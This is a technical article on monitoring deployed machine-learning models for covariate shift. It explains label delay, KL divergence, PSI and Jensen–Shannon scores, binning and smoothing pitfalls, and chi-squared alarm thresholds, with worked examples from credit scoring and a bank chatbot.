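# Detecting covariate shift in the inputs of deployed machine-learning models: divergence monitoring and its limits

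## Covariate shift and what can be watched without labels

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs while the relation between those inputs and the correct answers stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Suppose a lender builds a model from its past loans, and an advertising campaign then brings in much younger applicants. Age, income and debt relate to repayment as before, but the model now has to score people who were rare in its training data. Many teams look for such changes by comparing recent inputs with the training data and raising an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. They often measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence or a related measure.

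Teams monitor a deployed model's inputs because they have little else to monitor. The model returns a prediction for each input, but the correct answer, called the label, does not arrive immediately. If it did, the team could count errors. DDM and ADWIN, two standard drift detectors, track a model's error rate and signal when it changes, so they need labels.

### Why labels come late or never

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) sorts label latency into immediate, delayed and infinite, where the label never arrives. In most of the cases that matter here, labels are delayed, often for a long time. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, while disputes and investigations are completed, and at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. *Evidence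 Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives only several days for card fraud, after which a bank can assume that a payment nobody has complained about was genuine. The two fraud estimates probably differ because an assumption made after a few days without complaints is a weaker label than the result of a finished investigation. The same work gives delays of months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for clinical predictions.

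Sometimes labels arrive late because the model predicts what will happen over a long period. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, describes FICO credit scores as ranking consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the next 24 months. A lender can label a borrower as delinquent as soon as the delinquency occurs, but must wait the full 24 months to confirm that a borrower has avoided it.

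The model's own decisions keep other labels from ever arriving. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that credit underwriting and medical screening reveal outcomes only for the people they accept. A rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to repay or default. Accuracy on the accepted cases can therefore be misleading, however long the team waits.

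*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier that degrades over time, with a detector that fires when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) drops more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, the detector fired soon after the degradation began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired within the simulated period because the labels it needed had not arrived.

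Until labels arrive, the team has the inputs and whatever the model computes from them, such as its predicted scores and confidence. A fixed model's output depends only on its input, so the distribution of scores cannot change unless the distribution of inputs does, and monitoring the outputs adds less than it might seem to. Volumes of manual review can provide a little more information, since a human reviewer's judgement is a rough label.

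### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input, which a predictive model is trained to estimate.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits, and a public smoking ban then changes those habits. The data now contain fewer heavy smokers, but a heavy smoker's risk is the same as before.

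Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, is easier to describe with the factors the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y), where P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. In flu season, for example, more patients have flu, but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu in autumn, and 80% of flu patients and 20% of the rest have a fever. Then 26% of all patients have a fever, and about 31% of those with a fever have flu. If the share with flu rises to 30% in winter, 38% of patients have a fever, and about 63% of those have flu. The change in P(Y) alone has changed both P(X) and P(Y|X).

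Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, when interest rates rise, borrowers default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debts. If the applications look the same as before, comparing inputs cannot reveal the change. The flu winter is also concept drift by this definition, because the probability of flu given a fever has changed. The terms overlap, and authors define them differently.

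Real changes seldom fit the definitions of covariate shift or label shift exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that in an epidemic the prevalence of a disease changes and its symptoms may change too, through mutations or partly effective vaccines, which breaks the assumptions of both. They also call those assumptions unverifiable. Without labels, a team can monitor the inputs for evidence that P(X) has changed, but calling the change covariate shift also assumes that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, which the inputs alone cannot support.

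Under pure covariate shift, a model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly would still make the best available prediction for each input. Most models are approximations, though, and they fit best where the training data were dense. A straight line fitted to a curved cloud of points can do well in the middle and badly at the ends, so its error grows if a shift sends new inputs to the ends. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proposes weighting each training example by the ratio of its input's density in the target population to its density in the sample. This gives the best fit when the form of the model is wrong and there is enough data, but the ordinary unweighted fit is best when the form is right. Arthur Gretton, in the closing chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, reports that with plenty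 of data and careful tuning the weighting made a fairly small difference and did not always help. That suggests a flexible, well-fitted model can tolerate a good deal of covariate shift, although its average error may still rise if more of the new inputs are hard to predict.

### Two windows, a score and a threshold

The basic monitor compares a reference window, which is a sample of past inputs (usually the training data), with a production window, which is a sample of recent inputs (perhaps the last week's or the last thousand). It computes a score for the difference between them and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that the team chose beforehand. It repeats this each time a new production window fills.

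*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) describes divergence monitoring at banks. A bank sorts borrowers into a fixed number of risk categories and compares the share in each category today with the share in the population on which it built its model. The paper treats the reference shares as fixed and known, rather than as a second random sample, because the old and new groups of borrowers often overlap or depend on each other.

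For the score, let P be the distribution in production and Q the distribution in the reference. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all categories x. For each category, take the ratio of its production probability to its reference probability and then the logarithm of that ratio. Average these logarithms, giving each category its weight in production. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

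Take a single input with two values. In the training data half the loan applications came from phones and half from desktop computers, and in production the split is 80/20 in favour of phones. Then

KL(production‖reference) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

That number, 0.193, can be read as the rate at which evidence of the shift accumulates. If twenty applications follow the new split exactly, sixteen come from phones. That outcome is about 47 times, or e^(20 × 0.193) times, as probable under an 80/20 split as under a 50/50 split.

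KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the same example, KL(reference‖production) is 0.223 nats, so a threshold is hard to interpret unless the team states which direction it uses. The population stability index (PSI) adds the two directions together, which gives 0.416 here and makes the order irrelevant. If production contains a category that the reference lacks, KL(production‖reference) involves division by zero and is infinite. These calculations also take the probabilities as given, whereas a real monitor must estimate them from samples.

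### Where the practice comes from

Lenders were checking for changes in their populations well before machine learning had a name for the problem. In a bulletin, the OCC (1997), the US regulator of national banks, dated the first credit scoring models to more than 50 years earlier. It told banks to revalidate their models regularly and, in effect, warned about shifted inputs by listing among the abuses its examiners had found the use of models on products, applicants or regions they were not developed for. The mathematics for measuring such shifts already existed. Harold Jeffreys had published the symmetric divergence in 1948, and Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler the one-directional form in 1951. Potgieter and colleagues trace the PSI and its name to a 1994 work by Lewis, who also supplied the cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 that many banks still use. *A critical review of existing and new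 population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how credit scorers still test periodically whether the clients used to develop a scorecard represent the clients at review. Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, which dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments and aimed to correct a model's fit, not to monitor a model in use. When a listener at a later workshop asked why it was called covariate shift, Shimodaira concluded that the name had failed to convey its context. The term still caught on, helped by a 2006 workshop at the main neural-network conference and the book that grew out of it.

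### What an alarm can mean

This kind of monitor can fail in three ways, and the type of failure affects nearly everything a team might do in response.

A false alarm is one raised when the input distribution has not changed. This can happen because samples vary by chance. If applications still come evenly from phones and desktops, about 12% of windows of twenty applications will contain fourteen or more from one kind of device. A 14/6 window scores 0.082 nats, so with a threshold of 0.08, all of these windows would trigger false alarms.

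A nuisance alarm comes from a real change that does the model no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas define a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss in production exceeds its expected loss on the source data by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. The earlier move from 50/50 to 80/20 has a divergence of 0.193 nats whichever device gains share, but its effect on the error rate can vary, even if nothing else about the applications changes. If the model errs on 5% of applications from either device, its error rate stays at 5% and the alarm is a nuisance. If it errs on 15% of phone applications and 5% of desktop ones, a move to 80% phones raises the overall error rate from 10% to 13%, which is harmful under a tolerance of two percentage points but a nuisance under one of five. A move to 80% desktops lowers the error rate to 7%.

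A missed shift is a harmful change that raises no alarm, as in the clinic's winter. A model trained on the autumn patients puts the chance of flu at 31% even for someone with a fever, so if it has to answer yes or no, it answers no for everybody. It was wrong for 10% of patients in autumn and is wrong for 30% in winter. The share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 38%, a change that scores 0.035 nats, less than a fifth of the score for the phones. A threshold of 0.1 nats would therefore miss the winter shift, even though it would detect the change in the phones.

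Much of the literature uses one name for the first two of these errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas count any alarm on a benign shift as a false alarm, which fits their aim of testing for harm rather than change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) calls alarms on "non-deteriorating" shifts false positives. Solozobov likewise cites earlier work in which "false alarms" are real changes in the data that don't affect performance. Readers therefore have to check which error a reported false-alarm rate measures.

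With a fixed threshold, a larger production window makes false alarms rarer, because the sample shares settle near the true ones. But if a harmless change is large enough to exceed the threshold, a larger window makes a nuisance alarm more certain. A higher threshold reduces both kinds of alarm but causes more missed shifts. A team can usually tell whether an alarm was false by checking a fresh window of inputs. To learn whether it was a nuisance, the team needs to know the model's errors, which means waiting for labels or estimating what they would show.

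## Turning a stream of inputs into a divergence score

A monitor collects two windows of inputs, sorts each window into bins, counts the inputs in each bin, and sums the log-ratios of the resulting shares. Every step involves choices, some of which can change the score more than a real shift would.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model sorts each customer message to a bank's chatbot into one of five topics: balance inquiries, transactions, disputes, requests for information, and everything else.

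### Filling the windows

The bank's reference window holds 20,000 past messages, and each week's 3,000 new messages form a production window. This week 1,200 messages are about balances, 750 about transactions, 510 about disputes and 330 about information, and the other 210 are about something else. Dividing by 3,000 gives production shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.07. The reference shares, in the same order, are 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15.

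The score depends only on these ten numbers. If customers began writing in another language about the same topics in the same proportions, the score would be zero.

The right window length depends on the data. *Building A Clinical Data Drift Monitoring System* (Wilson, 2020) describes a monitor that Microsoft and Philips built for intensive-care data, and gives the example of comparing all of 2019 with all of 2018. Comparing whole years keeps winter illnesses from registering as a shift, but a fault that begins in January may go unnoticed for months.

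Whoever builds the monitor also has to decide how to handle missing values. Wilson's example code drops every row with a missing value in any monitored feature, and returns without running a test if no rows are left. If a blood-pressure monitor stopped reporting altogether, the drift test would not run, and a separate check of the data's format would have to catch the fault. If missing values had their own bin, the failure would show up in the score.

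### Choosing the bins

The chatbot's topics can serve as bins as they are, but a feature with thousands of possible values, such as the name of a merchant, needs grouping first. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the 50 most common values of each categorical feature and puts the rest into one bin called OTHER. A merchant that appears for the first time goes into OTHER, so it affects the score only if the share of OTHER changes.

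Numerical features need bin boundaries. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of the feature's values. Equal-frequency bins are split at percentiles of the reference window, so each holds the same share of the reference data. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend equal-frequency bins, or bins that follow a lender's rating grades, and advise against equal-width bins for skewed data such as default probabilities.

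Suppose the bank also monitors message length, which averages 60 characters and follows an exponential distribution, so longer messages are steadily rarer. One customer pasted a letter of 3,000 characters, so ten equal-width bins must each be 300 characters wide, and the first holds 99.3% of the reference. If the average rises to 90 characters, the first bin still holds 96.4% of messages, and KL(production‖reference) is 0.032. Ten equal-frequency bins give 0.074, and the exact divergence, without binning, is 0.095. Binning can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, and here the equal-width bins lose two thirds of the exact value.

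Equal-frequency bins have their own weakness, because the outermost bins are open-ended and can hide extreme values. If 5% of production messages were pasted documents of 10,000 characters, all of them would fall into the top bin. Its share would rise from 10% to 14.5%, and the score would be only 0.010. A separate bin for anything longer than the longest reference message would expose them, but its reference share would be zero, which would make the divergence infinite.

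Using too few bins hides changes within each bin, and with a single bin the score is always zero. If there are too many, each bin holds so few inputs that its share can change noticeably by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu say 10 to 20 bins are typical in credit risk, and ask for an expected count of at least five in every bin in both windows, or ten if the data are skewed. If a bin falls short, they suggest merging it with a neighbouring bin. They also advise computing the score with several numbers of bins to check whether the conclusion stays the same.

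Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, give a similar warning about information value, a measure of how well a variable separates good borrowers from bad ones. Very fine bins can inflate it by picking up sampling noise. Sudjianto and Burakov also prove that information value and PSI have the same formula, so the warning applies to monitoring with PSI too.

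### Summing the log-ratios

With P for production and Q for the reference, as before, the two KL divergences that make up the PSI combine into a single sum:

PSI = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions into a mixture, M = ½(P + Q), and then measures how far each lies from it:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, satisfies the triangle inequality, as an ordinary distance does.

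For balance inquiries, the term in KL(production‖reference) is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.188. The table gives every term for all four scores, in nats.

| Topic | Reference | Production | KL(production‖reference) | KL(reference‖production) | PSI | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.188 | −0.118 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Transaction | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.056 | −0.045 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
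| Dispute | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.028 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Information | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.066 | 0.120 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.053 | 0.114 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.097** | **0.104** | **0.201** | **0.025** |

(Because of rounding, the PSI column adds up to 0.202.)

Ba prints different totals of 0.0284 and 0.0327 for the two KL divergences and 0.0611 for the PSI. These are errors, because Ba's test statistic for the same data, 582.26, is 2 × 3,000 times the KL divergence, which implies a divergence of 0.097. Under the usual cut-offs, the correct PSI of 0.201 falls in the band for moderate change. Ba's conclusion that the cut-offs miss an obvious shift rests on the incorrect PSI of 0.0611, which falls in the band for "little change".

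A team that gets an alarm will want to know which topic caused it, and the KL terms are a poor guide. Ba ignores their signs and works out each topic's share of the total. Balance inquiries get 48% and are the only topic above Ba's suggested cut-off of 40%, so Ba locates the shift there. But much of each KL term reflects only the topic's change in share, P(x) − Q(x). These changes add up to zero across topics, so subtracting them from the terms leaves the total the same. Balance inquiries then account for 39% of the score, "other" for 27% and information for 25%, and no topic reaches the cut-off. The PSI shares are similar, at 35%, 30% and 27%. Two topics shrank, and together they contribute more to this shift than the growth in balance inquiries does.

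For small shifts, the scores are nearly proportional. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that the KL divergence is about half the PSI, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence about an eighth of it. In the chatbot example, half the PSI is 0.101 and an eighth is 0.025, both close to the actual values. Which score a team uses therefore makes little difference, provided it adjusts the threshold to match.

When a bin is nearly empty in one window, its PSI term can grow without limit, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays bounded. Sudjianto and Burakov prefer the PSI for monitoring for this reason, arguing that missing a real drift is worse than a false positive. Ba recommends Jensen–Shannon whenever some categories are small. Ba's advice seems safer, because a small category can easily be empty by chance.

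### Which distribution comes first

The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal when inputs appear or vanish, although the two directions give similar values in the table (0.097 and 0.104).

Suppose the bank launches a savings product, and 5% of messages are now about it. The other 95% divide among the old topics in the same proportions as before. The new topic had no share of the reference, so it has zero weight in KL(reference‖production) but makes KL(production‖reference) infinite. Each old topic has shrunk to 95% of its former share, so every log-ratio in KL(reference‖production) equals −ln 0.95 and the total is 0.051. With a threshold of 0.10, KL(reference‖production) would not trigger an alarm until messages on new topics made up 9.5% of production.

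The pattern reverses when a category of input disappears. If all the "other" messages moved to a different channel, KL(production‖reference) would be −ln 0.85, or 0.163, and KL(reference‖production) would be infinite.

Putting production first makes more sense if the team is worried about the model's errors. A model's predictions are least trustworthy on inputs unlike any in its training data, whereas inputs that have stopped arriving cannot cause errors. Their absence can still change the average error if they were unusually easy or hard. Ba also recommends putting production first, because teams want to know whether production has moved away from the training data. However, Ba puts the reference first in a second worked example, as do Karasan and Hekimoğlu in their definition.

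The PSI does not require choosing a direction, but *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* notes that it is infinite whenever a category appears in only one of the samples. It is also not perfectly symmetric for numerical features if the reference percentiles set the bin boundaries, because swapping the two windows moves the boundaries and changes the score.

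### Empty bins and smoothing

An infinite score is useless on a dashboard, so teams adjust the calculation to keep it finite. The score then depends largely on which adjustment they choose. The table shows KL(production‖reference) under different adjustments in the savings-product example, with 20,000 reference messages and 3,000 production messages, and includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence for comparison.

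| Treatment of the empty bin | Score |
|---|---|
| None | infinite |
| Leave out the infinite term | −0.049 |
| Merge the new topic with "other" | 0.007 |
| Add one message to every count | 0.30 |
| Add 0.00000001 to every share | 0.72 |
| Use Jensen–Shannon instead | 0.018 |

Leaving out the term is the worst of these, because the score falls below zero, the score for an unchanged distribution. Merging almost hides the new topic. Adding a small constant, known as smoothing, keeps the topic visible, but the constant determines the size of the score. Adding one to every count at least makes that size depend on the amount of data, since a topic with no messages among 20,000 gets a smaller reference share than one with none among 200. A fixed constant such as 0.00000001 is the same however much data there is.

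A code listing in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Bista offers the book's code for teaching and experiment, not as finished software, but people copy short functions like this one. The function takes one feature from the training data and from deployment, divides their combined range into 30 equal-width bins, adds 10⁻⁸ to the height of every bar in both histograms, rescales them, and computes KL(training‖deployment). It reports drift if the result exceeds 0.10.

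Consider a bin with 1% of the training data and, by chance, no deployment inputs. If the bins are one unit wide, that bin contributes

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.00000001) ≈ 0.14

The other bins together subtract about 0.01, which leaves the total above the threshold, so this one bin triggers the alarm. This can happen even when the input distribution hasn't changed, because a bin with a true share of 1% is empty in about 13% of deployment windows of 200 inputs. If the constant had been 0.0001, the bin would have added only 0.05.

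The score also depends on the input's units. The function adds its constant to a density, which is a bin's share of the data divided by the bin's width, so the constant matters more when the bins are wide. For example, if network latencies range from 0 to 3 seconds and the bins are 0.1 wide, a bin with 1% of the training data and no live data adds 0.16 to the score. If the same latencies are recorded in milliseconds, the bins are 100 wide, the same bin adds 0.09, and there is no alarm.

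The function barely responds to new inputs because it puts the training data first in the divergence. If 5% of deployment inputs were entirely new, it would return about 0.05. A single corrupt reading can make it even less sensitive. The largest value in either window sets the range, so one latency recorded as 3,000 seconds makes every bin 100 seconds wide. All the genuine readings then fall into the first bin, and the score stays near zero however much they have changed.

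### A KL detector that needs labels

Some detectors use the KL divergence to compare labels instead of inputs. In *Tracking Changes Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Continual Learning*, Basterrech and Woźniak (2022) split a stream into chunks of 250 labelled examples and divide the input space into a grid of bins. For each bin, their detector computes the share of examples in each class, then takes the KL divergence between those shares in one chunk and the next. It averages the results over the bins, and one version gives more weight to bins that hold more inputs.

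This measures change in P(Y|X), which is concept drift, and it needs labels for every chunk. If inputs moved from one bin to another while the class shares inside each bin stayed the same, the score would reflect only sampling noise, so it cannot replace an input monitor. It also compares neighbouring chunks instead of using a fixed reference window, so a slow change produces only a small difference at each step.

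The scores are quite noisy. Basterrech and Woźniak use five bins per input feature, so a chunk with four features spreads 250 examples over 20 bins, about 12 in each. They smooth the scores, for instance with a moving average over five chunks, and raise an alarm when the slope of the smoothed curve is too far from its average. They tested this on eight simulated streams with 20 drifts each. Thresholds of 1.5 to 1.75 standard deviations worked best, with almost no false positives above 1.5, though they call the results preliminary.

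### Estimating the divergence without bins

Because bins cause so many problems, statisticians have looked for ways to avoid them. The two main approaches both estimate the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) at each production input and then average its logarithm.

The nearest-neighbour method uses distances. If other production inputs lie close to x and reference inputs lie far away, production is denser there. With m production inputs, n reference inputs and d features, the estimate is

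KL(P‖Q) ≈ (1/m) Σ ln [ n r(x)ᵈ / ((m − 1) s(x)ᵈ) ]

where the sum runs over the production inputs, r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest reference input, and s(x) is the distance to the nearest other production input. (Sasaki, Noh and Sugiyama (2014), in *Direct Density-Derivative Estimation and Its Application in KL-Divergence Approximation*, print the fraction the other way up, which would give the result a minus sign.)

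Suppose the bank records how many seconds each customer spends typing. One production message is 0.02 seconds from the nearest other production message and 0.01 seconds from the nearest reference message. The reference message is closer, but the reference window holds nearly seven times as many messages. The ratio is (20,000 × 0.01) / (2,999 × 0.02), or about 3.3, so production is denser at that point and the message contributes ln 3.3, or 1.2, to the average. The method suits continuous measurements because two identical values have a distance of zero, which leaves the formula undefined. Whole-number features such as message length therefore need adjustment.

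Unlike the true KL divergence, this estimate depends on the units of the features when there is more than one feature, because changing the units can change which neighbour is nearest. The estimate is also biased. According to Sasaki and colleagues' formula, halving the main part of the bias takes about 1.4 times as much data with one feature and nearly six times as much with five. They reduce the bias by learning a separate distance measure for each point. In tests with five features and 500 to 2,000 samples, this method beat the plain nearest-neighbour estimate on all three kinds of distribution they tried.

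The other approach trains a classifier to tell production inputs from reference inputs. For the chatbot's topics, it produces the same ratios as before. The windows contain 1,200 production messages and 5,000 reference messages about balances, so a good classifier gives a balance message odds of 1,200 to 5,000, or 0.24, of coming from production. Multiplying by 20,000/3,000 to correct for the different window sizes gives 1.6, which is 0.40/0.25. The same calculation works for numerical features or text, without the need to choose bin boundaries.

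The accuracy of the divergence estimate depends on the classifier. If the classifier is too weak to detect any difference, the estimated divergence is zero. If it has memorised its training examples, the estimate is far too high unless the team scores it on inputs that were not used in training. In Sasaki and colleagues' tests, a related method that learns the density ratio without estimating either density underestimated the divergence on all three distributions.

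A poor estimate of the divergence can still make a good alarm, because an alarm only needs scores that are higher after a change than before it. Sasaki and colleagues also tested four estimators on accelerometer recordings, using them to find when people switched between activities such as walking and jogging. The method with the highest average detection score had greatly overestimated the divergence on two of the three simulated distributions, though its lead over their own method was too small to be statistically clear.

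Monitoring tools offer both classifier-based and nearest-neighbour detectors. *Data drift algorithm*, a page from the older documentation of Evidently AI's monitoring library, describes a classifier that separates reference text from current text. *Monitor shifts in operational data*, a tutorial for the Python library DataEval, includes both kinds of detector.

### What the tools compute by default

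Neither Evidently nor Google's monitoring service uses the KL divergence by default.

Evidently AI chooses a drift-detection method by the size of the reference window, according to its documentation. For up to 1,000 observations, it uses significance tests: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for numerical features, and a chi-squared test or a test of proportions for categorical ones. It reports drift when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. Above 1,000 observations, it uses distances and reports drift at 0.1 or higher. The *customize data drift* page gives the default distance for categorical features as Jensen–Shannon. For numerical features, the default is a rescaled Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The KL divergence and the PSI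 are options, also with a threshold of 0.1.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, Vertex AI uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence by default for numerical features. For categorical features, it uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any single category's share. In the chatbot example, this distance is 0.15, the change in the share of balance inquiries, and the other four topics don't affect it.

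NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from another monitoring tool, compares samples of 1,000 observations while moving the mean of one sample in steps. The Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the move, while the Jensen–Shannon distance reacts more strongly to the first small steps than to later ones, as expected of a score with an upper limit. A DataEval detector divides the Wasserstein distance between training and operational data by the distance between training and validation data. It declares drift if the ratio exceeds 1.4, so the distance needed to declare drift depends on how much two samples of normal data differ.

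Evidently's threshold of 0.1 is much stricter for some scores than for others. By the small-shift conversions, a KL divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a PSI of about 0.2, while a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1, which is a divergence of 0.01, corresponds to a PSI of about 0.08. In the chatbot's week, the PSI of 0.201 and the Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.157 would trigger alarms at 0.1, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.025 would not. The KL divergence would trigger one with the reference as its first argument (0.104) but not with production first (0.097).

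## Setting the alarm threshold for one comparison

Two windows of inputs from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the divergence between them is almost always above zero. A useful threshold must exceed the divergence that chance usually produces, which depends on the number of bins and the number of inputs in each window.

### How high a score chance can produce

If a feature has ten bins, each with 10% of the inputs, a window of 100 inputs has ten in each bin on average, but counts of seven or thirteen are common. Chance differences between two windows add up in the PSI instead of cancelling out, because P(x) − Q(x) and ln [P(x)/Q(x)] have the same sign whichever window has more inputs in the bin.

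When the differences are small, each PSI term is close to [P(x) − Q(x)]²/Q(x). If a bin's true share is π, the difference between its shares in windows of n and m inputs has a variance of π(1 − π)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by π leaves (1 − π)(1/n + 1/m), and adding this up over r bins gives

average PSI without any change ≈ (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and two windows of 100 observations each, the population stability index (PSI) of an unchanged feature averages about 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, which counts as a "moderate change" under the customary cut-offs.

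To set a threshold, a team also needs to know how far scores spread around this average. In large windows, the difference in each bin is close to normally distributed. After rescaling, the PSI behaves like a sum of squared standard normal variables. There are r − 1 of these and not r, because the differences add up to zero and the last one follows from the others. Such a sum has a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom:

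nm/(n + m) × PSI ~ χ²(r − 1), if both windows are samples

2m × KL(production‖reference) ~ χ²(r − 1), if the reference is fixed

The second formula applies when the reference window is so large that its shares are practically exact. The PSI is then multiplied by m and the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 8m. The result does not depend on the true shares, so the same threshold works for every feature with the same number of bins and the same window sizes.

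The G-test, a standard test for comparing counts, leads to the same chi-squared distribution, by a theorem Samuel Wilks published in 1938. The test divides the probability of the two windows when each has its own shares by their probability when both have the pooled shares. G is twice the logarithm of that ratio. Against a fixed reference, G is exactly 2m times the KL divergence. Ba recommends the G-test for anyone who only needs to decide whether the shares have changed.

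Potgieter and colleagues trace the chi-squared law to Kullback's own textbook, but credit scorers went on using fixed cut-offs. In the doctoral dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objected that these cut-offs ignored the rates of false alarms and missed shifts. Yurdakul and the dissertation's supervisor, Joshua Naranjo, then published a paper of nearly the same name in the December 2020 issue of *The Journal of Risk Model Validation* (issue introduced in Satchell, 2020, *Editor's Letter*). Their paper gives the law for two sampled windows.

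### The customary bands

In Lewis's scheme, a PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The chi-squared distribution gives a threshold for any false-alarm rate. With nine degrees of freedom, 5% of values exceed 16.92, so the 5% threshold for ten bins is 16.92 × (1/n + 1/m). The table applies this distribution to two windows of equal size.

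| Inputs in each window | Average PSI with no change | Chance of reaching 0.10 with no change | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.338 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 1 in 10 million | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | practically zero | 0.000034 |

A cut-off of 0.25 gives a 5% false-alarm rate when each window holds about 135 inputs, and a cut-off of 0.10 gives the same rate at about 340 inputs. Both cut-offs produce many false alarms with much smaller windows and almost none with much larger ones.

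Potgieter and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a million portfolios at each of several sizes, with a fixed reference. With ten categories and 50 borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of portfolios although nothing had changed. With 200 borrowers, it almost never did. When they simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1 and 500 borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of cases, which they count as a second failure of the cut-off. This criticism seems unfair, since a bank that chose 0.25 as its limit would not want to rebuild a model over a shift of 0.1. With a large window, the bank can measure the shift accurately, and it then has to decide whether 0.25 is the right limit.

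Advice on the bands varies. Sudjianto and Burakov put them at 0.02 and 0.10, citing long experience. With ten bins and 1,000 inputs per window, an unchanged feature would reach 0.02 about 35% of the time. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, describes 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one. It adds that the PSI tends to increase with sample size, so larger thresholds may sometimes be appropriate. For a fixed set of bins the reverse is true, because the part of the score due to chance shrinks as the windows grow.

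Haas and Sibbald (2024), in *Measuring Data Drift with the Unstable Population Indicator*, advise against any common cut-off and recommend setting one for each use case. The R package PDtoolkit has a function that returns chi-squared critical values as an alternative to the 10% and 25% cut-offs, according to its help page, *Population Stability Index (PSI)*. Regulation does not seem to be the main obstacle to changing the practice, since many regulators favour the PSI but do not typically require it, according to Folpmers in *Probability of Default Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index*.

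### Mistakes in applying the law

A team can easily make the mistake of using the fixed-reference formula when both windows are samples. Suppose it compares this week's 1,000 inputs with last week's 1,000, in five bins, and multiplies the PSI by m. The correct factor, nm/(n + m), is half as large. Doubling the statistic raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%, a result Ba found both from the statistic's theoretical distribution and by simulation. The error shrinks as the reference grows, but the rate is still about 7% when the reference is ten times the size of the production window.

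Potgieter and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they compare methods on real portfolios. They treat the reference as fixed but give the PSI the threshold for two samples of equal size, which is twice as high as it should be. With five categories, doubling the threshold would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.08%. The PSI therefore looks less sensitive than it would with the right threshold.

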